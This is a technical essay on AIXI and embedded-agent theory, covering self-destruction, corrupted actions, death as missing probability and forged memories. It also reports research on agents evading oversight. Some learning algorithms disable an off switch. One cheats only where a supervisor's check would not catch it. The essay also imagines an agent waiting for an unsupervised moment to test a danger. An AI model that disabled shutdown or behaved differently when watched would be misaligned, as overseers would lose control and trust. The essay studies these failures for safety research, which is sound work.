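The proof starts with an agent that has tried a behavior n times and never tries it again, although it keeps getting the chance. Some computable environment matches the real one until attempt n + 1, which leads to maximal reward forever. The agent's history is the same in both environments, so it would never make that attempt and would keep missing the reward, which means it is not asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore keep trying every computable behavior forever. If one of these behaviors has at least a probability δ of destroying the agent each time, the probability of surviving k attempts is at most (1 − δ)ᵏ, which shrinks to zero as k grows.

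The theorem covers any agent that picks actions, observes the payoff and can't rule out any computable environment in advance. It therefore has little to do with Cartesianism, and an accurate model of its own hardware would not protect the agent.

AIXI, however, is not asymptotically optimal, and it may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified Bayesian agent that has two actions. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives 0 before some unknown time i and 1 from then on, and the agent gives probability 1/2 to the possibility that i never comes. The rest of the prior is spread over the possible times, with 1/4 on the possibility that action 1 pays from the start. The discount factor is 0.9. At the first step, trying action 1 once and returning to action 0 if it fails is worth

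0.25 · 1 + 0.75 · 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.5875

which beats the 0.5 from never trying. But suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that action 1 never pays is now 102/103, and another attempt is worth at most

(102/103) · 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455

This is less than 0.5, so the agent gives up on action 1 for good. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable behavior in a dangerous world. AIXI explores only when it expects the information to be worth what it gives up, so curiosity alone is not a reason for it to act.

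Whether AIXI expects to gain by dropping the anvil depends on the universal computer that defines program length. Leike and Hutter proved that for any computable policy π and any positive threshold, there is a universal mixture under which AIXI follows π as long as π's expected reward stays above that threshold. Their mixture gives most of its weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows π and gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. While AIXI follows π, it can't discover that deviating would not have this effect. The choice of π can therefore make AIXI drop the anvil at step ten, or make it avoid anvils unless its expected reward becomes very low.

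The strong conclusion is therefore false for some universal computers, and its opposite is false for others. These computers are contrived, but Leike and Hutter saw no accepted way to choose a natural one. Wyeth and Hutter have since tried to prove what they call the commonly asserted failures of AIXI as an embedded agent. Their theorems are about how well a variant of AIXI predicts its percepts, and none shows that an agent will destroy itself.

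### Lessons before the anvil

Hutter thinks the anvil problem won't matter in practice. According to a commenter on Bensinger's dialogue who had discussed the problem with Hutter, he expects an agent to form a model of itself by watching its own actions through its camera, much as a person can see their own hand while writing. The agent would come to know all its hardware, except perhaps the part that produces and stores its actions. Hutter has also pointed out that people believed in immaterial souls for most of history and mostly got along fine.

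The exception in this reply matters because the steel box is the part that produces and stores the actions. Damage to the robot arm is an ordinary event in AIXI's environment, and AIXI can learn to avoid it after a few dents. A designer could therefore keep the processor in a distant server room and let AIXI risk only a remote-controlled body. That makes accidents to the processor less likely, but the server room is still part of the world that AIXI acts on.

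The comparison with humans is also incomplete, because people who believed in souls still felt pain and learned from it to protect their bodies, whatever they thought about their minds. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly. Some walk on a damaged foot until it turns septic, and some jump off roofs to impress their friends. Even children who can feel pain do reckless things, and one commenter under the dialogue wrote that his own would long ago have been maimed or killed if their parents hadn't watched them. Bensinger agreed, and replied that an agent might have to be able to represent itself as part of the world to reason well about changes to itself, but that it would also need other things, such as plenty of representative data.

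A designer can give AIXI something like pain by adding sensors that lower its reward whenever the hardware is under strain. AIXI wouldn't need to know what the signal meant, or even that it had a body. Xia suggests that a human supervisor could do the same with a button, reducing the reward a little when AIXI starts to lift the anvil. Xia also wants a long training period of barely safe experiments, such as sticking a magnet to a fuse and letting AIXI watch its right arm slow down. Xia argues that once AIXI has experienced eight dangers that each lower its reward more the closer it gets, it should easily predict that a ninth will too.

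Rob has several objections. The agent would learn only what its programmers consider deadly, because they would not punish it for approaching a danger they had overlooked. It might suspect that a large reward lies at the bottom of a cliff, and accept a small punishment at the edge to find out. It would also notice that punishments come only when someone's hand is near the button, so an unsupervised moment would be a good time to test the cliff. Rob concedes that a punishment about as large as all of AIXI's expected future reward might deter it, but thinks fear of that punishment could then dominate everything else AIXI did.

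The underlying difficulty is that an agent can't learn from fatal damage. A child who touches a stove learns from the burn, but an agent that wrongly expects to survive being hit by an anvil never receives the percept that would correct it. AIXI therefore has to extrapolate from smaller accidents to the fatal one. According to Rob, humans have an extra source of evidence because they see other people die and know that they are the same sort of creature. AIXI has no hypothesis under which it is the same sort of thing as anything it observes.

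Another commenter described a case in which AIXI could do without that knowledge. Suppose the agent runs on several machines in different cities that share all their data. When one machine is destroyed, the agent can no longer see or act in that city. After losing two or three, it could predict how losing the rest would affect its rewards without knowing that the machines were computing its thoughts. Someone asked why it should care about losing a city. The reply was that it would care to the extent that its rewards suffered, and that an agent with an accurate self-model would have no better reason. The agent can learn from these losses because each is partial, so the agent in the steel box, which has only one machine, could not learn this way.

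Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of supervision, for an agent they call Mentee. Whenever Mentee explores, a mentor chooses its actions. They prove that in the long run Mentee does at least as well as the mentor, and that its probability of handing control to the mentor goes to zero. The mentor only has to avoid dangerous actions, and may avoid many of them just because they are complicated and unfamiliar, while the supervisor with the button has to recognize every danger in time. But when Mentee isn't exploring, it maximizes expected reward under its own beliefs, so it could still drop an anvil on its hardware if it mistakenly expected more reward from doing so.

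### A faithful copy of a fatal action

Suppose AIXI's only optimal action at some history is to drop the anvil on the box. A program that matches AIXI exactly will drop the anvil and, like the melted box, will never violate the safety part of the specification. A refinement proof for this program would be correct, but it wouldn't show whether the box survives, because the specification doesn't mention the box.

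The liveness part requires another action after every percept. If the program drops the anvil, it can't produce the next action, and if it doesn't, its action isn't optimal. No program that runs only in that box can therefore be both live and optimal at that history, even with an oracle that makes AIXI's policy computable. A second box in another building could meet both requirements by continuing from the same history after the first is destroyed.

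Looser versions of refinement leave the program some choice. If AIXI values dropping the anvil and leaving it alone equally, the implementer can make the program leave it alone. An ε-optimal program can also leave the anvil alone when AIXI would drop it, if AIXI's estimate of the loss is below ε. In the example with weights of 0.99 and 0.01, suppose that dropping the anvil would raise the value of the "nothing" environment by 0.01. AIXI then prefers dropping it by 0.99 · 0.01 − 0.005 = 0.0049, so a program with ε = 0.01 may refuse. But if the benefit is zero, AIXI prefers to leave the anvil alone by 0.005, and the same program may still drop it, because ε-optimality allows the implementer to protect the hardware but doesn't require it.

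Pain signals and training don't affect any of this, because they change the percepts AIXI receives, not its definition. A program that refines AIXI still refines it after the engineers install the sensors. To prove that the box survives, the engineers would need a separate theorem that, for a particular universal computer, reward mechanism and course of training, no optimal action is ever fatal. This would be a specification of McCarthy's second kind, like the requirement that the aircraft land safely, and its assumptions would cover much more than the hardware assumptions of seL4. Nobody in the debate about the anvil has proved such a theorem. *Anvil Problem* mentions an argument that one could instead patch the definition by changing what AIXI does after actions it did not choose, but a program that refined the patched definition would refine a different ideal.

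## Can damage and death be treated as events in the environment?

One patch to AIXI's definition leaves the agent outside the world and treats damage to its hardware as an event in the environment. For AIXI, a jammed robot arm is like a video game in which a button has stopped working. AIXI's hypothesis class already contains such environments, so the definition needs only a small change. Destruction is harder to handle this way, because a destroyed agent receives no more percepts and the designer has to decide what value to give the missing ones.

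### Moving a fault across the boundary

Suppose the policy chooses one action and the machine carries out another, because somebody has crossed two wires or is interfering with the processor. Cole Wyeth, who has written with Hutter about AIXI's failures as an embedded agent, calls this action corruption. Let aₜ be the action the policy chooses at step t, bₜ the action the machine carries out, and hₜ = b₁e₁…bₜ₋₁eₜ₋₁ the actual history before step t. The corruption function f(bₜ | hₜ, aₜ) gives the probability that the machine carries out bₜ when the policy chooses aₜ after history hₜ. When there is no corruption, bₜ = aₜ with probability 1.

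One can attach f to either side of the boundary. Attached to the agent, it turns a policy π into the corrupted policy f∘π:

(f∘π)(bₜ | hₜ) = Σ over aₜ of f(bₜ | hₜ, aₜ) · π(aₜ | hₜ)

Attached to an environment μ, it produces the extended environment μᶠ, which receives the chosen actions, corrupts them, and then responds as μ would:

μᶠ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ over b₁…bₜ of μ(e₁…eₜ ‖ b₁…bₜ) · f(b₁ | h₁, a₁) · … · f(bₜ | hₜ, aₜ)

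Wyeth compares this to a friend in another room who has hacked into your game and sometimes changes your button presses. From your point of view, the friend is part of the game.

The toy agent from earlier has two hypotheses: either left gives a reward of 1 and right gives 0, or the reverse. Suppose left does give the reward, but somebody has crossed the wires so that choosing left moves the arm right, and vice versa. In the extended environment, choosing right then gives the reward, which matches the agent's second hypothesis.

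### Two versions of AIXI after a wrong action

AIXI as defined so far treats the recorded actions as given, even ones it would never have chosen. Wyeth compares it to someone who takes over the controller after watching a clumsy friend play. That person learns nothing about the rules of the game from the friend's bad moves.

The alternative ignores the recorded actions and recomputes what AIXI would have done. We fix a tie-breaking rule so that AIXI's choice is always definite. Let c₁ be AIXI's first action, and let cₜ be the action AIXI takes after the history c₁e₁…cₜ₋₁eₜ₋₁, which contains the real percepts but the recomputed actions. At step t, the recomputing version chooses cₜ.

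With the crossed wires, both versions of the toy agent start by choosing left. The arm goes right and the reward is 0. If the disk records what the arm did, the trusting version reads (right, 0), which its first hypothesis predicted, so it keeps choosing left and getting a reward of 0 forever. The recomputing version works out that it chose left and got 0, so it drops the first hypothesis and chooses right. The wires make the arm go left, and the agent gets a reward of 1 at every later step.

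The two versions behave identically on faultless hardware, so both refine AIXI in the sense of trace inclusion. The strictest form of refinement requires the agent to take an AIXI action on every history. Only the trusting version does this, and it handles damage worse than the other version.

If the fault lies between the box and the arm, the program can handle it without recomputing past actions by logging each action before sending it. Ordinary AIXI reading that log will behave like the recomputing version. Recomputation is needed when the fault comes before the log, for example in the processor, because the logged action is then already wrong. Recomputation multiplies the running time by about t at step t. It doesn't make an ε-optimal version any less computable, because the first recomputed action eventually stops changing, then the second, and so on.

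### The theorem and what it needs

Call the recomputing agent R. Wyeth's theorem states that

V(f∘R, μ) = V(AIXI, μᶠ)

with both values counted from the first step. The corrupted agent earns in the original environment exactly what an uncorrupted AIXI would earn in the extended one.

The proof is short. Fix a sequence of percepts e₁…eₜ. R's choices depend only on the percepts, so along this sequence it chooses c₁…cₜ whatever the machine carries out. The probability that the machine carries out b₁…bₜ and the percepts are e₁…eₜ is

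μ(e₁…eₜ ‖ b₁…bₜ) · f(b₁ | h₁, c₁) · … · f(bₜ | hₜ, cₜ)

Summing this over all possible b₁…bₜ gives μᶠ(e₁…eₜ ‖ c₁…cₜ), by the definition of μᶠ. An uncorrupted AIXI that received the same percepts in μᶠ would also have chosen c₁…cₜ, so each percept sequence has the same probability in both cases. Rewards are part of the percepts, so the expected rewards match too. The first step of the argument fails for the trusting version, because its choices depend on what the machine carried out.

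The equation holds for any f, but it is useful only if f is computable. In that case μᶠ belongs to AIXI's hypothesis class whenever μ does, and AIXI can learn about the corruption as it learns about anything else. If f is not computable, the equation may imply only that the damaged agent does as badly as AIXI would in an environment it can't learn.

R also needs an intact memory of its percepts, since it recomputes everything from them. It must recompute correctly, even though someone may have tampered with the processor it uses. The theorem allows f to replace R's output, but not to spoil the recomputation in a way that affects later choices. A real program would only approximate AIXI's actions, and more computing power would improve the approximation. Wyeth thinks such a program might classify its earlier, poorer choices as corrupted and conclude that acquiring computing power prevents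 corruption. He hasn't been able to prove whether this happens.

Although the agent discards its recorded actions, it can recover them by observing itself. If the percepts show unambiguously what the arm did, R can compare what it chose with what happened. Wyeth argues informally that such an agent could learn to protect its own hardware this way. Engineers would first tamper with the processor in small, reversible ways, and R would see its arm fail to carry out the chosen actions. The simplest explanation would involve the physics of the processor, and the same physics would predict that crushing it makes the failure permanent. R would believe that the processor can interfere with its choices, but never that the processor computes them.

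R might take this too far and decide that its choices never matter, since the processor's physics determines the arm's movements even when nothing is wrong. Wyeth answers that predicting the arm from physics is hard, whereas R knows its own choice for certain, so the hypothesis that the arm obeys R gives better predictions whenever the hardware works. That seems plausible, but it depends on program lengths that nobody has calculated.

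One could also stop treating actions as inputs and predict actions and percepts as a single sequence. Wyeth and Hutter analyzed an agent of this kind in an environment where each percept repeats the preceding action. They showed that for some sequences of actions, the agent's predictions never become reliable. These sequences are adversarial, and the agent might never produce them itself, but the predictions of AIXI's own mixture become reliable in this environment whatever the actions are. Treating actions as inputs therefore has an advantage, even if it keeps the agent outside the world.

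### Ten steps with a jamming output

Suppose an agent has ten time steps and can choose a safe action with a reward of 0.7 or a risky one with a reward of 1. Each risky action has a 0.3 probability of leaving the agent's output permanently stuck on a third action, which has a reward of 0. Rewards are not discounted.

A planner that ignores the jam expects 10 from taking the risky action every time. In fact, the output still works at step k with probability 0.7ᵏ⁻¹, so it gets

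1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + … + 0.7⁹ = (1 − 0.7¹⁰)/0.3 ≈ 3.24

In the extended environment, the jam is part of the rules. Let Vₙ be the best expected total with n steps left and a working output. Then V₀ = 0 and

Vₙ = the larger of 0.7 + Vₙ₋₁ and 1 + 0.7 · Vₙ₋₁

The risky action gains 0.3 now and loses 30 percent of the value of later steps, so it is worthwhile only if those steps are worth less than 1. Nothing follows the last step, so the agent should take the risk there. With two steps left the actions are tied, and with more than two left the safe action is better. Nine safe actions followed by a risky one are worth 9 · 0.7 + 1 = 7.3.

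However, the theorem guarantees only what AIXI would get in the extended environment, which is not necessarily 7.3 because it depends on how likely AIXI thinks a jam is. A planner that knew about jams but put the probability at 4 percent would take the safe action once and then the risky action nine times, for an actual average of about 3.90. A jam also reveals the risk too late for the agent to use that information, which is why Wyeth's engineers have to start with faults they can undo.

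### How learning algorithms respond

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) tested how ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn from rewards by trial and error, respond to corrupted actions. It extended the standard model of reinforcement learning problems, the Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The modified-action version adds a function that gives the probability of each executed action, given the state and the agent's whole policy. This function can represent broken motors, human supervisors and damage the agent does to itself.

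They compared four algorithms. Q-learning estimates the value of an action as its reward plus the value of the best action in the next state, so it assumes that it will be free to take that best action. Sarsa uses a particular next action instead of the best one. The "virtual" variant uses the action the policy chooses, and the "empirical" variant uses the action the machine executes. Evolution strategies don't distinguish between these actions. They try out whole policies and keep those that earn more reward.

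The researchers proved that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge on the values for a world without modification, provided every action is executed infinitely often in every state. A permanent jam would violate this condition. They then ran all four algorithms in three small simulated worlds. In the first, a supervisor may stop the agent unless it disables its off switch. In the second, a bottle of whisky gives a small reward but makes later actions erratic.

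In the third world, the agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and whether to do it honestly or cheat. Honest work earns a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while cheating earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would cheat there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a penalty of 3.

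| Algorithm | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky | Behavior under the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Picks reality, would cheat in both, and gets caught |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | Same as Q-learning |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Picks the simulation and cheats there |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No | Picks reality, cheats there, and would be honest in simulation |

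No algorithm both left the off switch alone and avoided the whisky, because each either took account of modifications or didn't. Langlois and Everitt point out that a designer can get both behaviors by choosing which action Q-learning records. If it records the action it chose before the whisky interferes, the interference becomes part of the environment and the agent learns to stay sober. If it records the executed action when the supervisor steps in, it still doesn't take the off switch into account. The designer faces the same choice between trusting AIXI's record and recomputing it, and trusting the record is useful here because the agent then leaves the off switch alone.

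The supervisor in the third world also shows a limit of Wyeth's construction. His f can depend on the action just chosen and on what has happened, but not on what the agent would do in some other situation. Langlois and Everitt note that a modification can't be rewritten as a change to the environment if the modification depends on the rest of the policy. So the theorem doesn't cover an operator who reads the agent's code and switches it off because of a plan it hasn't yet carried out. *Discovering Agents* (2022) later redrew Langlois and Everitt's model to make clear that the agent sees the state when it decides, but not the result of the modification.

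Engineers have since used extended environments in work on safety filters, which check a robot's proposed action and replace it if it looks dangerous. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the one-step version of μᶠ, in which safe actions lead to the same next states as before and each unsafe action leads to the average result of its possible replacements. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) specifies that algorithms learning only from their current policy's behavior must record the proposed action, while others can record either the proposed action or its replacement. The paper also warns that an agent may come to depend on the filter and do badly without it.

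A recent theorem comes closer to guaranteeing the 7.3. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that if a filter prevents every violation of the safety constraint and otherwise interferes as little as possible, an agent trained in the filtered environment converges to the best policy that satisfies the constraint. This is possible because the filter protects the agent while it learns, whereas the agent with the jamming output has no such protection. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment, so that robots learn tactics that avoid needless overrides.

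It matters that the agent in the extended environment still pursues the original reward. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studied learners whose only goal is to avoid being stopped. In one test, a supervisor stopped a simulated lander whenever it came down too fast near the ground. The learner avoided being stopped by staying away from the ground, so it never landed.

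All of this assumes that f is fixed, even if the agent has to learn it. When nobody knows how the output will fail, one can plan for the worst case. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) trains a policy against an opponent that, with a fixed probability, replaces the policy's action with its own. The resulting policies also did better when nothing interfered. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023), which counts actuator failure among its examples, gives an algorithm for this problem that needs close to the least possible experience. AIXI instead averages over all the corruptions it considers possible, so it can neglect one it thinks unlikely.

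### Death as missing probability

A jammed agent still receives percepts, but a melted one doesn't. Martin and colleagues give two definitions of death. The first is the reading of missing probability mentioned earlier, under which the agent's chance of dying after history h and action a in an environment ν is the semimeasure loss

L(h a) = 1 − Σ over e of ν(e | h a)

The policy needs the latest percept to choose an action, so if no percept comes, there is no next action.

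Under their second definition, the agent is in a death state if it will receive the same "death percept" at every later step, whatever it does. They prove that the two definitions are equivalent for an agent that maximizes value, provided the death percept has a reward of 0. Given an environment with missing probability, one can build a matching environment that assigns that probability to entering the death state. Every policy has the same value in both environments, because the death state adds only zeros to the sum of rewards. AIXI therefore treats death as worth 0, although its definition doesn't state that value.

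Adding a constant to every reward can change the agent's behavior here, unlike in most decision problems, because the implicit reward of 0 for death stays fixed. Martin and colleagues consider an agent that knows its true environment and has at least one action whose value isn't 0. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, death is the worst possible outcome, and the agent never takes an action that is certain to kill it. If all rewards are negative, death is the best outcome, and the agent takes such an action as soon as one is available.

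If we subtract 1 from each reward in the ten-step example, the safe action gives −0.3, the risky one 0, and the jammed output −1. The cautious plan is then worth 7.3 − 10 = −2.7 and the reckless one about 3.24 − 10 = −6.76, so the cautious plan is still better. Replacing the jam with death makes no difference under the original rewards, because a jammed output and a dead agent both get 0. Under the shifted rewards, the cautious plan is still worth −2.7, but the reckless one is worth 0, since both the risky action and death give 0, so the agent should take the risky action every time.

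Martin and colleagues suggest that this could serve as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was capable enough to find a way, before it could become more dangerous. They add that a suicidal agent is itself a hazard, and that designing a reasonably safe way for it to die would be a serious problem.

They also show that AIXI becomes more confident of survival the longer it survives, however dangerous the environment really is. Any risky environment μ has a safe counterpart, obtained by scaling up the probabilities of the percepts at each step until they sum to one. Each time AIXI survives a risk, the safe counterpart gains weight relative to μ. Only the agent's death could count as evidence for μ, but AIXI can't learn from its own death.

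For example, suppose an agent starts out thinking an action is equally likely to be harmless or to kill with probability 0.3 each time. After the agent survives ten uses, the weight of the deadly hypothesis has been multiplied by 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028, and the agent gives it a probability of about 2.7 percent. If the action really is deadly, only about 3 agents in 100 survive ten uses, but all of them are confident that it is harmless.

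Martin and colleagues also prove that if μ is computable, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the path it follows goes to zero with probability 1. This result is informative only if the agent has some chance of surviving forever. With a constant 30 percent risk of death at every step it has none, so only the step-by-step result matters. AIXI also need not conclude that it is immortal. It stops expecting risks to kill it by taking them and surviving, so if it never jumps off a cliff, it can go on believing that a jump would kill it.

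### Is the missing probability really death?

AIXI's mixture is missing probability for a reason unrelated to danger. It includes every program that can supply predictions, and no algorithm can filter out the ones that eventually stop producing output. A program that stops after step 50 may describe a world that ends there, or it may just be a poor predictor. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) say they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match the chance of death.

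They propose treating the missing probability as ignorance. The hypothesis then stands for a set of probability distributions, each of which divides the missing probability differently among the possible continuations. A policy's value is its expected value under the distribution in this set that is worst for it. This is calculated with the Choquet integral, which extends ordinary expected value to non-additive probabilities. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, and the result is AIXI's usual value function.

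The two readings separate when 0 isn't a possible reward. In an example that Wyeth and Hutter call perilous, action 1 pays 1, while action 2 pays 2 but ends the interaction half the time, before the reward arrives. The reward at step t counts for 2⁻ᵗ. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. If the missing probability is death, always taking action 2 is worth

2 · (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3

and the agent should play safe. If it is ignorance, the worst that can follow the silence is a reward of 1 at every step. The value W of always taking action 2 then satisfies W = ½ · (1 + W/2) + ½ · 1, which gives W = 4/3, and the agent should take action 2. The worst-case rule is more reckless here than the death reading, because its worst case is a life of small rewards.

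On the other hand, adding a constant to every reward shifts every policy's worst case by the same amount, so it doesn't make the agent switch from avoiding death to seeking it. The worst-case value is also easier to compute in some settings. A program can approximate it from below whenever it can approximate the environment, the policy and the rewards from below, which isn't generally true of the value under the death reading when rewards are negative. But Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone is no reason for pessimism, and they leave open whether some way of scaling the probabilities to sum to one would be better justified.

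They also generalize AIXI from rewards to a utility function over whole histories. If a history that stops early is interpreted as death, the designer must assign a utility to every such history. The utility of being destroyed is then an explicit part of the specification, so an engineer can at least see it.

### A refinement relation in expected reward

Wyeth's theorem suggests a definition of refinement for damaged agents. Fix a fault model f. A program P refines AIXI in expected reward, up to an error ε, if

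V(f∘P, μ) ≥ V(AIXI, μᶠ) − ε for every environment μ in the hypothesis class

A perfect recomputing agent meets this condition with ε = 0. As in crash refinement, the fault appears on both sides of the comparison, so a machine with a broken arm has to match an ideal agent whose arm is also broken. AIXI's definition needs no new states for this, because the fault on its side is part of the environment.

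Like ε-optimality, this requirement is much weaker than trace inclusion. It is also easier to meet when AIXI itself performs poorly. If AIXI gives jams so little weight that it takes the risky action ten times, the target in the ten-step example falls from 7.3 to 3.24. A program then counts as a correct implementation even if it jams its own output as often as AIXI would.

Destruction fits the same definition if f replaces every later action with "nothing happens". This f doesn't depend on the policy's choices, so it doesn't matter that the melted box no longer makes any. But both sides must give the same value to whatever percepts would have followed. If death is worth 0, a program that needlessly destroys its box will usually fall short of the target when rewards range from 0 to 1, but may exceed it when they range from −1 to 0.

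The guarantee also holds only if f changes nothing but the output. If a fault alters the stored percepts, the program will correctly recompute what AIXI would have done, but after a history that never happened.

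## What happens when the agent's memory can be altered or the agent copied?

AIXI's policy takes the history as input, on the assumption that an agent has one true history. Altering the agent's memory breaks this assumption because the stored record then describes events that didn't happen. Copying the agent also breaks it. Each copy's record may be accurate, but the same history now leads to two next percepts, and AIXI's definition doesn't specify which is the agent's own.

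### True and counterfeit histories

In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring (2012) study altered memory by letting the environment write the agent's memory. At each step, the agent reads its memory and acts, and the environment returns a complete new memory. Usually this is the old memory with the latest action and observation added, but the environment can return any memory, though it can't change the agent's program.

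A remembered history is *true* if it contains one action and one observation for every step so far, and if each of the agent's memories is the beginning of the next one. Otherwise it is *counterfeit*. A history is *policy-consistent* if every action in it is the one the agent's policy would have chosen after the observations recorded up to that point.

Their first theorem is that the agent can prove that some histories are fake. It recomputes its past actions, as Wyeth's agent does to cope with corrupted actions, and compares them with the recorded ones. Suppose the toy agent with two left-or-right hypotheses keeps its whole history, which is (left, 0), (right, 1). If an intruder changes "right" to "left", the agent will notice, because after getting 0 on the left it would have gone right. The file-system checker missed this kind of edit. But if the intruder changes both steps to (left, 1),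 the agent finds nothing wrong, because it would have started with left and, after a reward of 1, gone left again.

Their second theorem is that the number of undetected changes can grow in proportion to elapsed time. The environment lets the memory grow for N steps, cuts off the last N/2, replaces the last remaining observation with a different one, and starts again. The remembered actions still match the policy because the false observation comes after all of them. With N = 4, the environment makes about 250 undetected changes in 1,000 steps, and the agent remembers only about 500 steps. An interrogator could use this to ask a question, erase it from the agent's memory and try another.

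### Forging a history of the right length

A clock that the environment can't alter would reveal the missing steps, so Orseau and Ring ask whether an environment can still forge a history of the right length. They answer this with arguments rather than proofs, and their conclusions differ for three kinds of agent.

The environment is computable and the ideal agents are not, so an environment that forges memories can't, in general, work out what the agent would have done. A prediction-seeking agent, which gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts the next observation, is still vulnerable. In a world where every observation is 0, or one where every observation is 1, it soon predicts perfectly and its behavior becomes computable. After enough steps, the environment can write a complete history of either kind that is consistent with the agent's policy, and can switch between the two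 at every step. The agent's memory then alternates between a lifetime of 0s and a lifetime of 1s, and the agent never finds a mismatch.

Orseau and Ring argue that the same trick works on a reward-seeking agent such as AIXI, because in some environments it stops exploring and its behavior becomes computable. More exploration might not help, since the agent would still have to collect rewards most of the time, and the environment could forge its history if those times were predictable. The agent might try to encrypt its history, but that could work only in environments that let it write to its own memory.

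Orseau and Ring conclude that an environment can make only finitely many undetected changes to the history of a knowledge-seeking agent, which chooses actions that rule out hypotheses about its environment as fast as possible. If the real environment could always predict these actions, a second environment could respond identically to the predicted actions and differently to all others, and the agent would never tell the two apart. This contradicts an earlier result of Orseau's, which implies that the agent eventually would. Orseau and Ring admit that their argument has a gap, because the environment might turn a real history into a false one by some simple rule, without predicting anything.

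Even if the conclusion is right, a deterministic program that approximates the knowledge-seeking agent doesn't have the same protection. The program is computable, so the environment can contain a copy of it, generate any observations, and run the copy to fill in the actions. The resulting history has the right length and is consistent with the program's policy by construction.

### A coin that beats every deterministic agent

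In some environments, determinism is the problem. In an example from Orseau and Ring, the agent can go left or right, and the environment always replaces the agent's entire memory with one of two messages, "no reward" (worth 0) or "reward" (worth 1).

1. At step 1, the environment ignores the action and returns "no reward".
2. At step 2, it notes the action and again returns "no reward".
3. At every later step, it compares the action with the one from step 2. If they are the same it returns "no reward", and if they differ it returns "reward".

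A deterministic agent always does the same thing when it reads the same memory. If it goes left at step 2 after reading "no reward", it will read "no reward" and go left at step 3, and so on forever. Its average reward is 0. An agent that flips a coin chooses a different action from the one it took at step 2 half the time, so its average reward approaches 1/2.

An agent that picks uniformly at random does even better when there are more than two actions. With |A| actions, it picks an action different from its action at step 2 with probability 1 − 1/|A|. Orseau and Ring's proof gives the average as 1/|A|, but that is the probability of repeating the action, which is the same only when there are two actions. Correcting this makes the theorem stronger, since with ten actions the random agent averages 0.9 rather than the proof's 0.1, while every deterministic agent still gets 0.

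Very little randomness is needed. Take a program that goes left with probability 0.99 when it reads "no reward" and always goes right when it reads "reward". It will probably go left at step 2, then keep going left for about 100 steps until it goes right by chance. It then reads "reward" and goes right forever. Including the one-in-a-hundred case in which it went right at step 2, its long-run average is about 0.995. If the probability of going left rises from 0.99 to 1, the average falls to 0. A program can therefore choose the same action as a deterministic policy at least 99 percent of the time on every memory and still have a completely different long-run reward.

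### Why this defeats refinement of a deterministic ideal

AIXI never needs to flip a coin to choose between two actions, because the value of flipping is an average of the actions' values and can't exceed the value of the better one. This reasoning assumes that the agent knows its true history. With an intact memory, a deterministic agent that knew the rules could win easily by going left at step 2 and right from step 3 on, because the histories before those steps differ and a deterministic policy can prescribe different actions for different histories.

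A program that matches AIXI exactly on whatever its memory contains can't do this, because its memory is the same before both steps. With any deterministic rule for breaking ties, it gets 0 in Orseau and Ring's environment, which is the worst possible result. To get more, it must randomize after "no reward". But unless AIXI values the two actions equally at that point, the specification forbids one of them, so strict refinement of AIXI guarantees a result of 0.

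Recording the lost history in the proof would reveal the program's failure but not fix it. An engineer could add a history variable that records every real step, so that the refinement mapping can supply the abstract agent with a true history. *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+* (2017), a guide to such proofs in Lamport's specification language, explains that a history variable helps when the specification keeps track of past events longer than it has to. But the program can't read this variable, so the abstract agent would go right at step 3 and the program would go left.

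Randomness also makes forgeries harder to detect. An agent can expose a forgery by recomputing its past actions only if its policy determines them, and Orseau and Ring leave open how a randomizing agent could check its own history. The source of randomness must also be somewhere the environment can't reset. An ordinary random number generator computes each number from a stored seed. If the environment restores the same seed along with the same message, the generator produces the same number every time.

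### An agent that doubts its memory

Orseau and Ring also define an agent that allows for changes to its memory. Its policy π gives a probability for each action a when the memory is m, written π(a | m). Because the environment may have written anything in m, the agent doesn't know its past actions, or even how many steps have passed. The best policy is the one that maximizes

Σ over ν of ρ(ν) · V(π, ν)

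where ρ(ν) is the prior weight of environment ν and V(π, ν) is the value of π in ν from the first step, with each new memory produced by ν. The maximization chooses the entire policy in advance, before the agent has read any memory.

This definition isn't enough for an agent that has just read m to infer which environment it is probably in. To do that, the agent needs the probability that each environment would produce m. If the environment ignores actions, one can list the steps at which m appears. If actions affect the environment, the probability depends on what the agent did earlier, which depends on what it remembered then, and the agent no longer knows what that was. Planning ahead leads to the same regress, because the agent's future self won't know its past either.

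Orseau and Ring cut the regress by treating all past sequences of actions as equally likely. For deterministic environments q with prior weights w(q), the probability of m is

P(m) = Σ over q of w(q) · Σ over t of (γₜ/Γ) · F(q, t, m)

Here F(q, t, m) is the fraction of the |A|ᵗ possible action sequences of length t after which q returns m at step t. The weights γₜ/Γ add up to one and favor early steps. The agent can't treat all steps as equally likely, because there are infinitely many of them.

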